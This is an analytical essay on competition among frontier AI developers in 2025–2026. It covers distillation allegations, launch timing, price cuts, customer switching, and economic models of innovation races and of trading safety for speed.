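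In DeepSeek's experiments, distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, worked much better for a small model than repeating the stronger model's training. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another on answers that R1 had written. On the same mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47.0% and the second scored 72.6%.

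In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. DeepSeek's researchers later denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but acknowledged that V3's training data, gathered from the web, probably included text generated by other companies' models.

Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

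Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argued that DeepSeek's share was too small to have done much for its models. Other critics replied that Anthropic had itself trained on other people's work, and had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. Their reply is about whether the complaint is fair, not whether distillation helps labs catch up.

DeepSeek's experiment used about 800,000 examples, which allows a rough comparison. The exchanges attributed to DeepSeek amount to less than a fifth of that number, and those attributed to MiniMax to about 16 times as many. If Anthropic's figures are right, distillation could have contributed a lot at MiniMax and probably contributed little at DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check the figures or tell how many of the exchanges were used in training.

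Distillation helps a follower approach the model it imitates but gives it no obvious way to surpass that model, so it can't explain how Google and OpenAI retake the lead from each other. If distillation were the main way Chinese developers kept up, their lag should grow when leaders restrict access.

### What could make leads last longer?

Leading developers have begun to restrict access to their models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers. Rivals without access can't query the model to distil it. But many restrictions are brief. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a rollout to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

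Hiding a model's reasoning protects a lead less than withholding the model does. Imitators lose the most useful training data, the intermediate steps, but they can still collect final answers and use a program to check their own model's attempts and reward the correct ones. R1 suggests that hidden reasoning can slow a capable rival by months at most.

A shortage of computing power could matter more. Followers have so far saved on training, as with Kimi K2.5, but they also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. If the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss came from much larger runs, a company without enough chips couldn't repeat it even if it knew exactly how OpenAI did it. The wider gap on Artificial Analysis's new index fits that explanation, but it fits benchmark tuning equally well.

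If a company's AI sped up its own research, its lead would help it get further ahead. When companies progress at equal rates, a follower stays the same distance behind. But suppose two companies start level, and one gains 29 points a year, the recent pace on Anthropic's own index, while the other gains 15. After six months, the first would be 7 points ahead, and the second would need almost six more months to reach the score the leader already has.

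Public scores did not show such a divergence by October 2026, when the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within 3 points of one another. Models held back from release might show one. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a held-back model that was ahead of its public flagship by the company's own measure, but nobody has published scores for both models on the same scale.

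## Do rivals respond to a leader's release?

A frontier model takes months to build, so a company that launches one a few days after a rival cannot have built it in response. In that time, it can change the launch date, the price, or who may use a model it already has. If it has been holding back a model better than any yet released, it can even raise the released frontier within days by launching early. Building a more capable model in response takes longer. To show that a company did so, we would need evidence that it changed its research plans after the rival's release, and that enough time had passed for the change to affect a model.

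A model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, helps apply this test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. TecAdmin lists Astra's knowledge cutoff as 18 May, three weeks before Anthropic released the first Fable model. OpenAI may have adjusted the post-training over the summer, but the pretraining data predate the whole Fable series.

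### Two code reds

Google issued an internal "code red" shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Unveils More Advanced Model As Race With Google Heats Up*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. This quick response relied on existing technology, since Bard first ran on a version of LaMDA, which Google had described in 2021 but had not offered for general use.

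In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, and in December, about a year after ChatGPT's release, it released the first Gemini models. A year is long enough to build a more capable model in response, and the merger shows that Google did change its plans. But Google had been building large language models well before ChatGPT, so any estimate of how much later Gemini would have come without ChatGPT is a guess.

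The roles were reversed three years later, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the ECI on 18 November 2025. In early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a company memo and called for redirecting resources to improve ChatGPT faster. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The memo came at most ten days before the launch, so OpenAI must have started developing the model earlier. The memo may have led OpenAI to bring the launch forward or put more people on the final work, but this is an inference from the dates.

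On launch day Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 "has had less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared". He expected to end the code red by January. He had reason to play down the threat, since OpenAI was trying to win business customers and had committed to spending more than $1 trillion on infrastructure. Still, up to April 2026 OpenAI's released models stayed close to their earlier trend, so the code red had no visible effect on the company's rate of progress.

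### Launches on the same day, and one that few could use

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Both companies must have had their models ready beforehand. One may have picked the day because of the other, but the shared date doesn't show which.

Rival releases coincided again on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, calls GPT-6 Sol a dud and finds GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to the flagship, Astra. If he is right, OpenAI launched the weaker version when a much better one was nearly finished. That would fit a hurried launch, though OpenAI may have set the date long before.

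Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave rivals less reason to hurry, because most customers could not buy the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, which was again too soon for it to have made the model more capable in response.

Rivals later adopted similar limits on access. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Cyber. Google gave cyber defenders a preview of Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, according to TecAdmin, before its general release on 10 November. OpenAI and Google may have been imitating Anthropic, or they may have arrived at the same policy independently, since their models had also become capable enough to be dangerous if misused and the US government had vetted the first users of GPT-5.6.

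### Prices respond faster than models

Until 2026, the makers of closed models seldom changed a price after launch. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from July 2023 to December 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. In a given week, 1.8% of closed models' prices changed, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. At that rate, a closed model's price lasts about a year on average. New versions usually cost about as much as the ones they replaced, so competition gave customers better models at about the same price.

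In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) argues that competition began to drive price cuts earlier, in May 2024. Du used a Chow test, which checks whether two separate trends fit the data better than one, and found a significant break in token prices that month (p = 0.005). The test can't identify the cause of the break, and OpenAI released its cheaper GPT-4o the same month, so a technical advance is also a plausible explanation. Du also found that the market became less concentrated over three years, by roughly as much as if two equal competitors had become five.

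In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna 34 days after announcing it, and the price of GPT-5.6 Sol after 56 days. The table combines Woolf's timeline with TecAdmin's November prices. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, for input, output and cached input (text the model has processed earlier in the same job).

| Date (2026) | Model | New price | Earlier price |
|---|---|---|---|
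| 30 July | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | 1 / 6 / 0.10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 5 / 30 / 0.50 |
| 1 September | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 | 10 / 50 / 1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 / 1 | |
| 22 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
| 22 September | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 |
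| 29 September | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.10 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| 9 November | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 / 40 / 0.20 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| 17 November | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 40 / 0.40 | 10 / 50 / 1 |

Woolf sees a tit-for-tat between OpenAI and Anthropic, but he infers this from the order of events. Some pricing details support him. GPT-6 Astra had the same three prices as the first Fable 5 in June, which suggests OpenAI used Fable as its reference. With GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI lowered the price of cached input to 5% of the input price, the ratio Anthropic had set for Opus 5.5 a week earlier. In November, OpenAI cut Astra's input and output prices to exactly the level Anthropic had announced eight days before.

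The first and largest price cut was probably aimed at a different rival, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Woolf reproduces an OpenAI chart in which GPT-5.6 Luna, at its old price, would have been worse value than DeepSeek's model.

Both companies credit the September price cuts to efficiency gains that they are passing on to customers. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the financial software company Ramp, told Fortune that they are in a price war. Both explanations could be true, because even a company without competitors lowers its price when its costs fall. In the textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, such a company passes on half of the saving. Competition pushes companies to pass on more. Outsiders don't know either company's costs, so they can't calculate how much of the saving customers received.

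The price of cached input matters a lot for programming, because an AI agent rereads the whole earlier conversation at every step. Suppose a job uses 97 million tokens of cached input, 2 million of new input and 1 million of output:

| Model | Launch (2026) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | $167 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $167 |
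| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $75 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $95 |

In this example the two November flagships have the same headline prices, but the job costs a quarter more on Astra. OpenAI's cut only brought Astra down to about what Anthropic had charged eleven weeks earlier. This assumes both models need the same number of tokens, but OpenAI claims Astra needs far fewer.

### Ten days in November

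The launches of 9 to 18 November are the densest group so far. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, on the 9th, with a 20% price cut (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Google followed with Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster everyday model, on the 12th. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th, and Google added Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th.

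*Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's answer to GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier. TecAdmin gives Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff as June, before Astra's launch, so the base model was probably not a response to Astra, though the price may have been. Forlini says Anthropic was under pressure from slowing revenue growth in the third quarter and from OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, which had gained ground because it was cheaper. On this account, Anthropic was responding to months of lost business as much as to any single launch.

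OpenAI responded to Fable 5.2 most openly in its marketing. Its launch material compared the new Astra with Fable, which was then eight days old. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Since the two models have the same input and output prices, nearly all of the cost difference must come from the number of tokens they use. The comparison favours OpenAI, because OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at a lower one. The scores also cover different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable.

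Google priced Carbon at $2 for input and $10 for output, a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for their flagships. This was an introductory offer, and Google planned to double both prices on 1 December, so the pricing doesn't fit a simple price war. The offer also covered Gemini 4 Argon, which had been on sale since October. Google may have meant it to win customers while rivals were launching, or it may have been an ordinary promotion.

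### Do users leave when a rival launches?

A company has to respond to a launch only if it might lose customers. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tested whether new models draw users from existing ones, using daily usage data for 249 models on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. He looked at the launches of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of each new model rose quickly, then levelled off within a few weeks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model did not obviously change. Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook all the models he compared it with, none of which visibly lost users. He concluded that some launches mainly bring in new use.

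Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues extended the work to six launches, tracking use of the new model and the five most popular existing ones for 20 days before and after each launch. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet launched, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without an immediate drop in use of other models. These results agree with Altman's remark about Gemini 3, but the OpenRouter data leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, and the code red was about those users.

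Neither study had a control group, and OpenRouter's growth could hide a model's losses to a rival. Total use rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day in three months, or 1.8% a day. At that rate, use of a model that kept its market share would grow by 43% in 20 days. If a rival's launch reduced that expected use by 30%, the model's usage would look flat. Market shares did shift between companies. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, and Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year. xAI then gained share from both after launching Grok Code Fast 1, even though the 20-day chart had shown no immediate switching.

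Many customers use several models at once, which makes switching easier. Fradkin found that two popular programming tools, Cline and Roo Code, each sent work to models from several companies. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90% of their use into one model. Only OpenAI's models were widely used on Azure in that period, so these figures mostly describe switching between versions of them.

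A new flagship also competes for only part of the market. In December 2025, about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring 0.6 or less on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best model scored above 0.7. This may be why the largest price cut of 2026 (80%) was on a small model, and the flagships' headline prices fell only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, meaning that a 1% lower price goes with about 1.1% more use. At that elasticity, a 20% price cut would raise use by 28% and revenue by 2.5%. But they measured this among companies selling access to the same open-weight model, where customers lose almost nothing by switching. Some of the response also came from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a cheaper seller automatically. Demand for Claude or GPT is probably less sensitive to price. At an elasticity of −0.5, the same cut would reduce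 revenue by about 11%, at least in the short run. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had reason to cut prices only if serving the models had become cheaper, or if they feared losing customers for good.

That fear may have grown since these studies. Woolf says developers can now try another model by changing a single setting, and he sees little keeping them with one company.

### How much clustering would chance produce?

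Companies that launch models often will sometimes launch on the same day by chance. Amar Ujala's count of 2026 models covers 322 days, or about 230 working days. OpenAI launched 14 models on about ten days, and Anthropic had 12 launch days. If all the launches fell at random on working days, the two companies would be expected to share 10 × 12 / 230 = 0.52 launch days. They shared at least two, 5 February and 22 September. Chance alone would produce two or more shared days about one time in ten.

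For November the relevant event is a launch from each of the three companies within ten days. Take one launch from each, all on random dates. If the earliest falls on a given day, 10³ − 9³ = 271 combinations of dates keep all three within ten days, so the chance is about 271 / 322², or 0.26%. Multiplying by the number of possible combinations gives the expected number of such groups:

| Launches counted | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Expected groups |
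|---|---|---|---|---|
| All launch days | 10 | 12 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Flagships only | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0.24 |

If every model counts, groups of launches like November's should occur several times a year even if no company responds to another. The flagship row, which uses a rough count of each company's strongest general models, still gives about a one-in-five chance of such a group in the period. If each company doubles its launches, the expected number of groups rises eightfold.

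The order of launches is slightly better evidence. OpenAI announced a flagship 17 days after Fable 5, two days after Fable 5.1 and eight days after Fable 5.2. If OpenAI's five flagships had been launched at random times over the period, the chance of one arriving within 17 days after a given date would be about 23%, and the chance of this happening three times in a row would be about 1%. But the Fable launches and the 17-day limit were chosen after the fact. The first gap grows to 29 days if it is counted from the model that Anthropic released twelve days before Fable 5. The two companies may also launch at similar times for shared reasons, such as their planned stock market listings. OpenAI's launch schedules from before each Fable announcement would show whether it moved its dates.

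## Does rivalry speed up progress, and does the size of the steps matter?

Launch dates and price cuts mostly show how companies sell models they have already built. Rivalry could also change how much they spend on research and how many precautions they take, and so how fast the frontier advances. Economists have modelled such races since the 1960s, usually with patents in mind. Their answers differ largely because they make different assumptions about what a company can still do after falling behind.

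### Would a company without rivals slow down?

Suppose one company has the only good AI model and earns $10 billion a year from it. A better model would earn $13 billion but would replace the old one, so the company would gain only $3 billion. A newcomer with no sales to lose would gain the full $13 billion if its model made the old one worthless. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect (Gilbert 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*).

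Arrow's monopolist faces no threat from newcomers. In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that must outspend a newcomer to win the patent on the next technology. Suppose the monopolist would earn $13 billion a year if it won. If the newcomer won, the old model could still compete with the better one, and competition would lower prices, leaving the newcomer with $5 billion a year and the former monopolist with $4 billion. Winning is therefore worth $5 billion a year to the newcomer but $9 billion to the monopolist, the difference between $13 billion and $4 billion, so the monopolist invests early to keep the newcomer out.

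Large steps favour newcomers, while small ones give the monopolist more reason to pre-empt them. If the new model makes the old one worthless, winning is worth $13 billion to either company, so the monopolist loses its advantage in the bidding. When research is uncertain, the monopolist may even try less hard than the newcomer, because it would often be hurrying to replace its own profits. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, concluded that the monopolist then wins the patent less than half the time.

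Pre-emption works only if the winner can exclude everyone else, and AI developers rarely can. DeepSeek, for example, soon matched OpenAI's first reasoning models. A contract for scarce chips is closer to Gilbert and Newbery's auction, because the highest bidder gets chips that its rivals then can't use.

While OpenAI had no close rival, it made GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter, which fits Arrow's argument. But its attempt at a stronger successor had also disappointed, so technical difficulty may explain the pause just as well.

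### Why more racers finish sooner

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modelled a race among *n* identical firms. Each spends an amount *x* at the start, which gives it a chance *h*(*x*) per year of making the discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. The average wait for the first discovery is 1/(*n* × *h*(*x*)) years. Once there are at least two firms, each new rival leads the others to spend less, because they are less likely to win. The discovery still comes sooner, because the new firm raises the combined chance of discovery by more than the others' cuts lower it.

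The example in the table assumes an interest rate of 10%, a cost that quadruples when a firm doubles its chance of success, and a prize that a lone firm would take five years on average to win.

| Firms | Spending per firm (lone firm = 100) | Total spending | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 months |
| 2 | 108 | 216 | 29 months |
| 4 | 77 | 308 | 17 months |
| 8 | 46 | 365 | 11 months |

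Loury also found that the firms spend more than would be best for them as a group. Each firm ignores how its effort lowers the others' chances, and the firms duplicate much of each other's work.

In this model, a firm that has done research for three years is no closer to success than one that started today, so no firm can be ahead. The model describes AI poorly, because AI developers accumulate data, code and experience.

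### Can a small lead end the race?

If experience does count, a tiny lead can decide the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models two firms that would both lose money if both stayed in the race to the end. The firm that started first will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that it will never quit, so the other firm must. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one drops out at once, even if it is only a day behind.

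Fudenberg and colleagues identified two ways for a follower to stay in the race. When research has several stages, a follower can jump ahead by getting lucky and finishing a stage first. And if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, the follower can catch up before the leader reacts. Both conditions hold in AI, where developers go through pretraining and several kinds of post-training, and hide their best models for months.

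Economists disagree about whether the leader or the follower tries harder. In Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, likewise found that both firms work harder once the follower catches up. But Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader can rely on its accumulated knowledge while the follower spends more to close the gap. The follower always spends more when experience has diminishing returns, but increasing returns give a firm more reason to keep building on what it knows. AI-assisted research would probably have increasing returns, since a better model would help its owner build the next one.

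### Competition that helps, then hurts

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined these effects in a model where firms advance step by step. An industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. The model has four main quantities:

- γ, the size of a step. A firm one step ahead needs 1/γ as much labour as its rival to make the same product, and earns a profit of π₁ = 1 − 1/γ.
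- *h*, the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, without any research of its own.
- Δ, the strength of competition, from 0.5 to 1. Level firms each earn (1 − Δ)π₁, so at 0.5 they share the leader's profit and at 1 they earn nothing.
- *n*, a firm's rate of innovation, which costs it *n*²/2.

When interest rates are negligible, a firm that is level with its rival innovates at the rate

*n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2Δπ₁) − *h*,

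and a laggard at the rate

*n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2π₁) − *h* − *n*₀.

More competition makes level firms innovate faster and laggards innovate more slowly. When level firms compete hard, they earn little, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this escaping competition. A laggard earns nothing, and catching up would only make it level with its rivals. The harder level firms compete, the less a laggard would gain by catching up, so it has less reason to innovate.

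The overall effect depends on how often firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to move, so industries spend more of their time level, and stronger competition helps. When competition is intense, one firm soon pulls ahead and the discouraged laggard takes a long time to return. Industries then spend most of their time with one firm ahead, and more competition hurts. With γ = 2 and *h* = 0.3 a year, the formulas give:

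| Competition (Δ) | Level firm's rate | Laggard's own rate | Time with one firm ahead | Innovations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

Half of these innovations come from laggards catching up and do not advance the frontier. The total hardly changes in this example, even though a firm level with its rival innovates at a rate more than 50% higher. Strong rivalry can therefore make the leading firms visibly more frantic without speeding up the industry much.

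The curve also appears in British data. Aghion and colleagues followed 311 firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, weighting each by how often later patents cited it, and treated lower profits relative to sales as a sign of more competition. Innovation rose with competition up to about the level in the median industry, then fell. Because innovation can also affect competition, they looked at changes in competition caused by privatisations, antitrust rulings and the opening of the European single market, and found a similar curve.

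Nobody can place frontier AI on this curve with confidence. Outsiders don't know how much AI developers spend to serve their models, and developers keep much of their work secret instead of patenting it.

### Small steps, large steps and the AI record

In this model, a laggard has to match the leader before passing it, and copying limits the gap to one step. Small steps therefore keep firms close together, where rivalry is most intense. Larger steps create larger gaps but also make catching up more valuable. With Δ at 0.75 and *h* at 0.3, a lead lasts 2.3 years on average if the step size γ is 1.2, and 1.4 years if γ is 4. Even if nobody could copy the larger step, the lead would last 1.8 years. This result depends on the assumption that a large step costs no more than a small one.

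If a follower can skip the matching stage, one large step can put it ahead of everyone. The leader is then less secure, but leading may still be worth more if it earns enough while it lasts. For example, a lead that earns $1 billion a month for six months is worth $6 billion, while one that earns $5 billion a month for two months is worth $10 billion.

| Kind of race | How long a lead lasts | Gap | Effort |
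|---|---|---|---|
| Experience counts, no leapfrogging | To the end | Never closes | The follower quits |
| Several stages, leapfrogging possible | Until the follower finishes a stage first | Can reverse at once | Strongest when firms are close |
| Step by step | Until the laggard copies or matches the leader | At most one step | Strong when level, weaker for laggards |

The record contradicts the first row. The lead keeps changing hands, and followers have not quit. Even Meta, which fell far behind with Llama 4, spent heavily and nearly caught up within a year. The small gaps between the leading companies fit the step-by-step model, but their behaviour fits it less well. In the model, the leader stops innovating because copying would cancel any further gain, whereas OpenAI mostly beat its own records. The model also assumes that a follower must match the leader before overtaking it, but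 Anthropic went straight from behind to ahead with Claude Fable 5.

AI therefore looks most like a race in stages with small steps, in which companies overtake one another by narrow margins. If so, models of such races would predict strong effort from all the leading companies. Spending on each new AI model would be a better test of this than scores are, but the companies do not publish it.

### Trading safety for speed

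These models treat progress as harmless. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

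Take two teams that know nothing about either team's capability. If one lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/2. Neither team wants to change its choice when the two are equal, which gives

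*s* = μ/(2*e*),

up to a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50%. If the teams mind each other's success only half as much, both choose full safety.

With maximum enmity, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
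|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 83% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More teams increase the risk in all these cases. A larger μ lowers it, because cutting corners makes less difference to who wins. Information raises the risk because teams then know when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it gambles, and a leader that knows a rival is close can't take many precautions without risking its lead. In the last row, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so at full enmity a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 30%.

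There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak, reckless team is then unlikely to win. When enmity between teams is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

Experiments suggest that people who are losing do take more risks. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with people in a similar game, where unsafe development earns more in every round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses all its earnings and the prize. Laggards gamble in such games but are discouraged in Aghion and colleagues' model, because a gamble costs little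 at the time, while catching up by research costs money at once.

### What the models of 2026 add

Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* makes a single choice, whereas the two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading company's capability exceeds the safety level, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

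When the two companies start level and at the edge of safety, both do better by keeping to the pace of safety research than by racing if the effective yearly risk from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down together. If joint racing raises profits by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, this threshold is a 10% yearly risk. Above it, slowing down can last without a government order. Over a middle range of risk, however, racing is also stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

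Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that information about progress is dangerous, but the teams in their model cannot respond to what they learn by punishing a rival or returning to restraint. Frontier developers make repeated choices over years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably applies better to them. However, a lab that learns it is narrowly behind just before a major launch is closer to the one-off race that Armstrong and colleagues model.

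Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety and research into more capable AI. Racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

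The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to spend half their computing power on research, which produces that speed. He calculates that, at this pace, impatience and each lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on others explain only a small part of the hurry, and he attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. But labs in the model earn nothing from customers along the way, so the model omits an obvious reason to hurry even without rivals.

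The 69-month figure also implies an extreme rule. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so halving the share used for research delays the finish only from 18 months to 22. By the same formula, delaying it to 69 months would require cutting the research share from 50% to about 0.06%. The comparison is therefore between racing and something close to a halt, not between three competitors and a typical monopoly.

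Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every finding immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. He acknowledges that in practice labs publish late and only in part. DeepSeek's R1 paper, for example, helped followers, but DeepSeek did not share its finding from the start.

### Has rivalry sped up AI?

Spending on AI has grown along with rivalry, but so have other causes of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold, which implies that spending on chips grows roughly 1.85-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for about a third of the growth in computing power sold, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Nobody knows how much of that spending is due to rivalry, since a monopolist with fast-growing sales would also buy more chips.

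Progress can also cause rivalry. After ChatGPT succeeded, investors and competitors saw that there was money to be made, so the number of companies and the amount of spending might have risen together even if neither affected the other. Aghion and colleagues were able to use changes in government policy to separate cause from effect. The nearest equivalent in AI, the US order suspending Claude Fable 5, lasted far too briefly to reveal an effect on research.

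Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in early 2024, which provides a rough test of how rivalry affects progress. Grossman and Shapiro's model predicts more effort from both companies, but only OpenAI's progress on the ECI sped up much afterwards. OpenAI had lost its lead, so this fits the idea of escaping competition. But its acceleration came with reasoning models, which needed research that had probably begun before Claude 3 Opus appeared. OpenAI's later code red produced no visible change in its rate of progress.

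AI-assisted research makes the comparison even harder. METR guesses that it caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but even if that is right, rivalry may have pushed Anthropic to adopt the tools sooner. To separate the two effects, we would need to compare today's AI industry with one that had the same chips and ideas but only one developer, and no such industry exists. Rivalry probably raises spending and shortens the time between a result and its release, but nobody has measured its effect on the long-run rate of progress.

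### Does a safety-minded company speed up the others?

Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, yet it builds some of the most capable models. Defenders of this strategy argue that researchers need frontier models to study their dangers, and that less careful companies would lead if Anthropic stayed behind. Gan notes that people inside the industry similarly object to restraint because a lab that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival. Critics reply that a strong competitor shows others what is possible, attracts more money and makes every company hurry.

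Gan's model gives some support to each side. When one lab adopts the slower, coordinated pace, the others slow down too, but only part of the way. A lab's speed therefore affects its rivals, though a lab that stops on its own achieves much less than a common rule would. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize is divided, so they won't necessarily reinforce one lab's restraint.

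The early record partly supports the defenders. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in 2022 but didn't release it to the public, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November anyway. Until June 2026, Anthropic also seldom had the most capable public model overall, so its releases rarely showed rivals that a higher level of general ability was possible. They could still have shown rivals what was possible in programming, where Anthropic's models were often stronger than their general scores suggested.

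A lab can put commercial pressure on its rivals without having the best model. A company that loses customers to Claude, for example, has a reason to cut its prices and improve its own models. In Gan's model, adding a lab makes each of the others race harder, provided the industry's total risk at a given research share stays the same.

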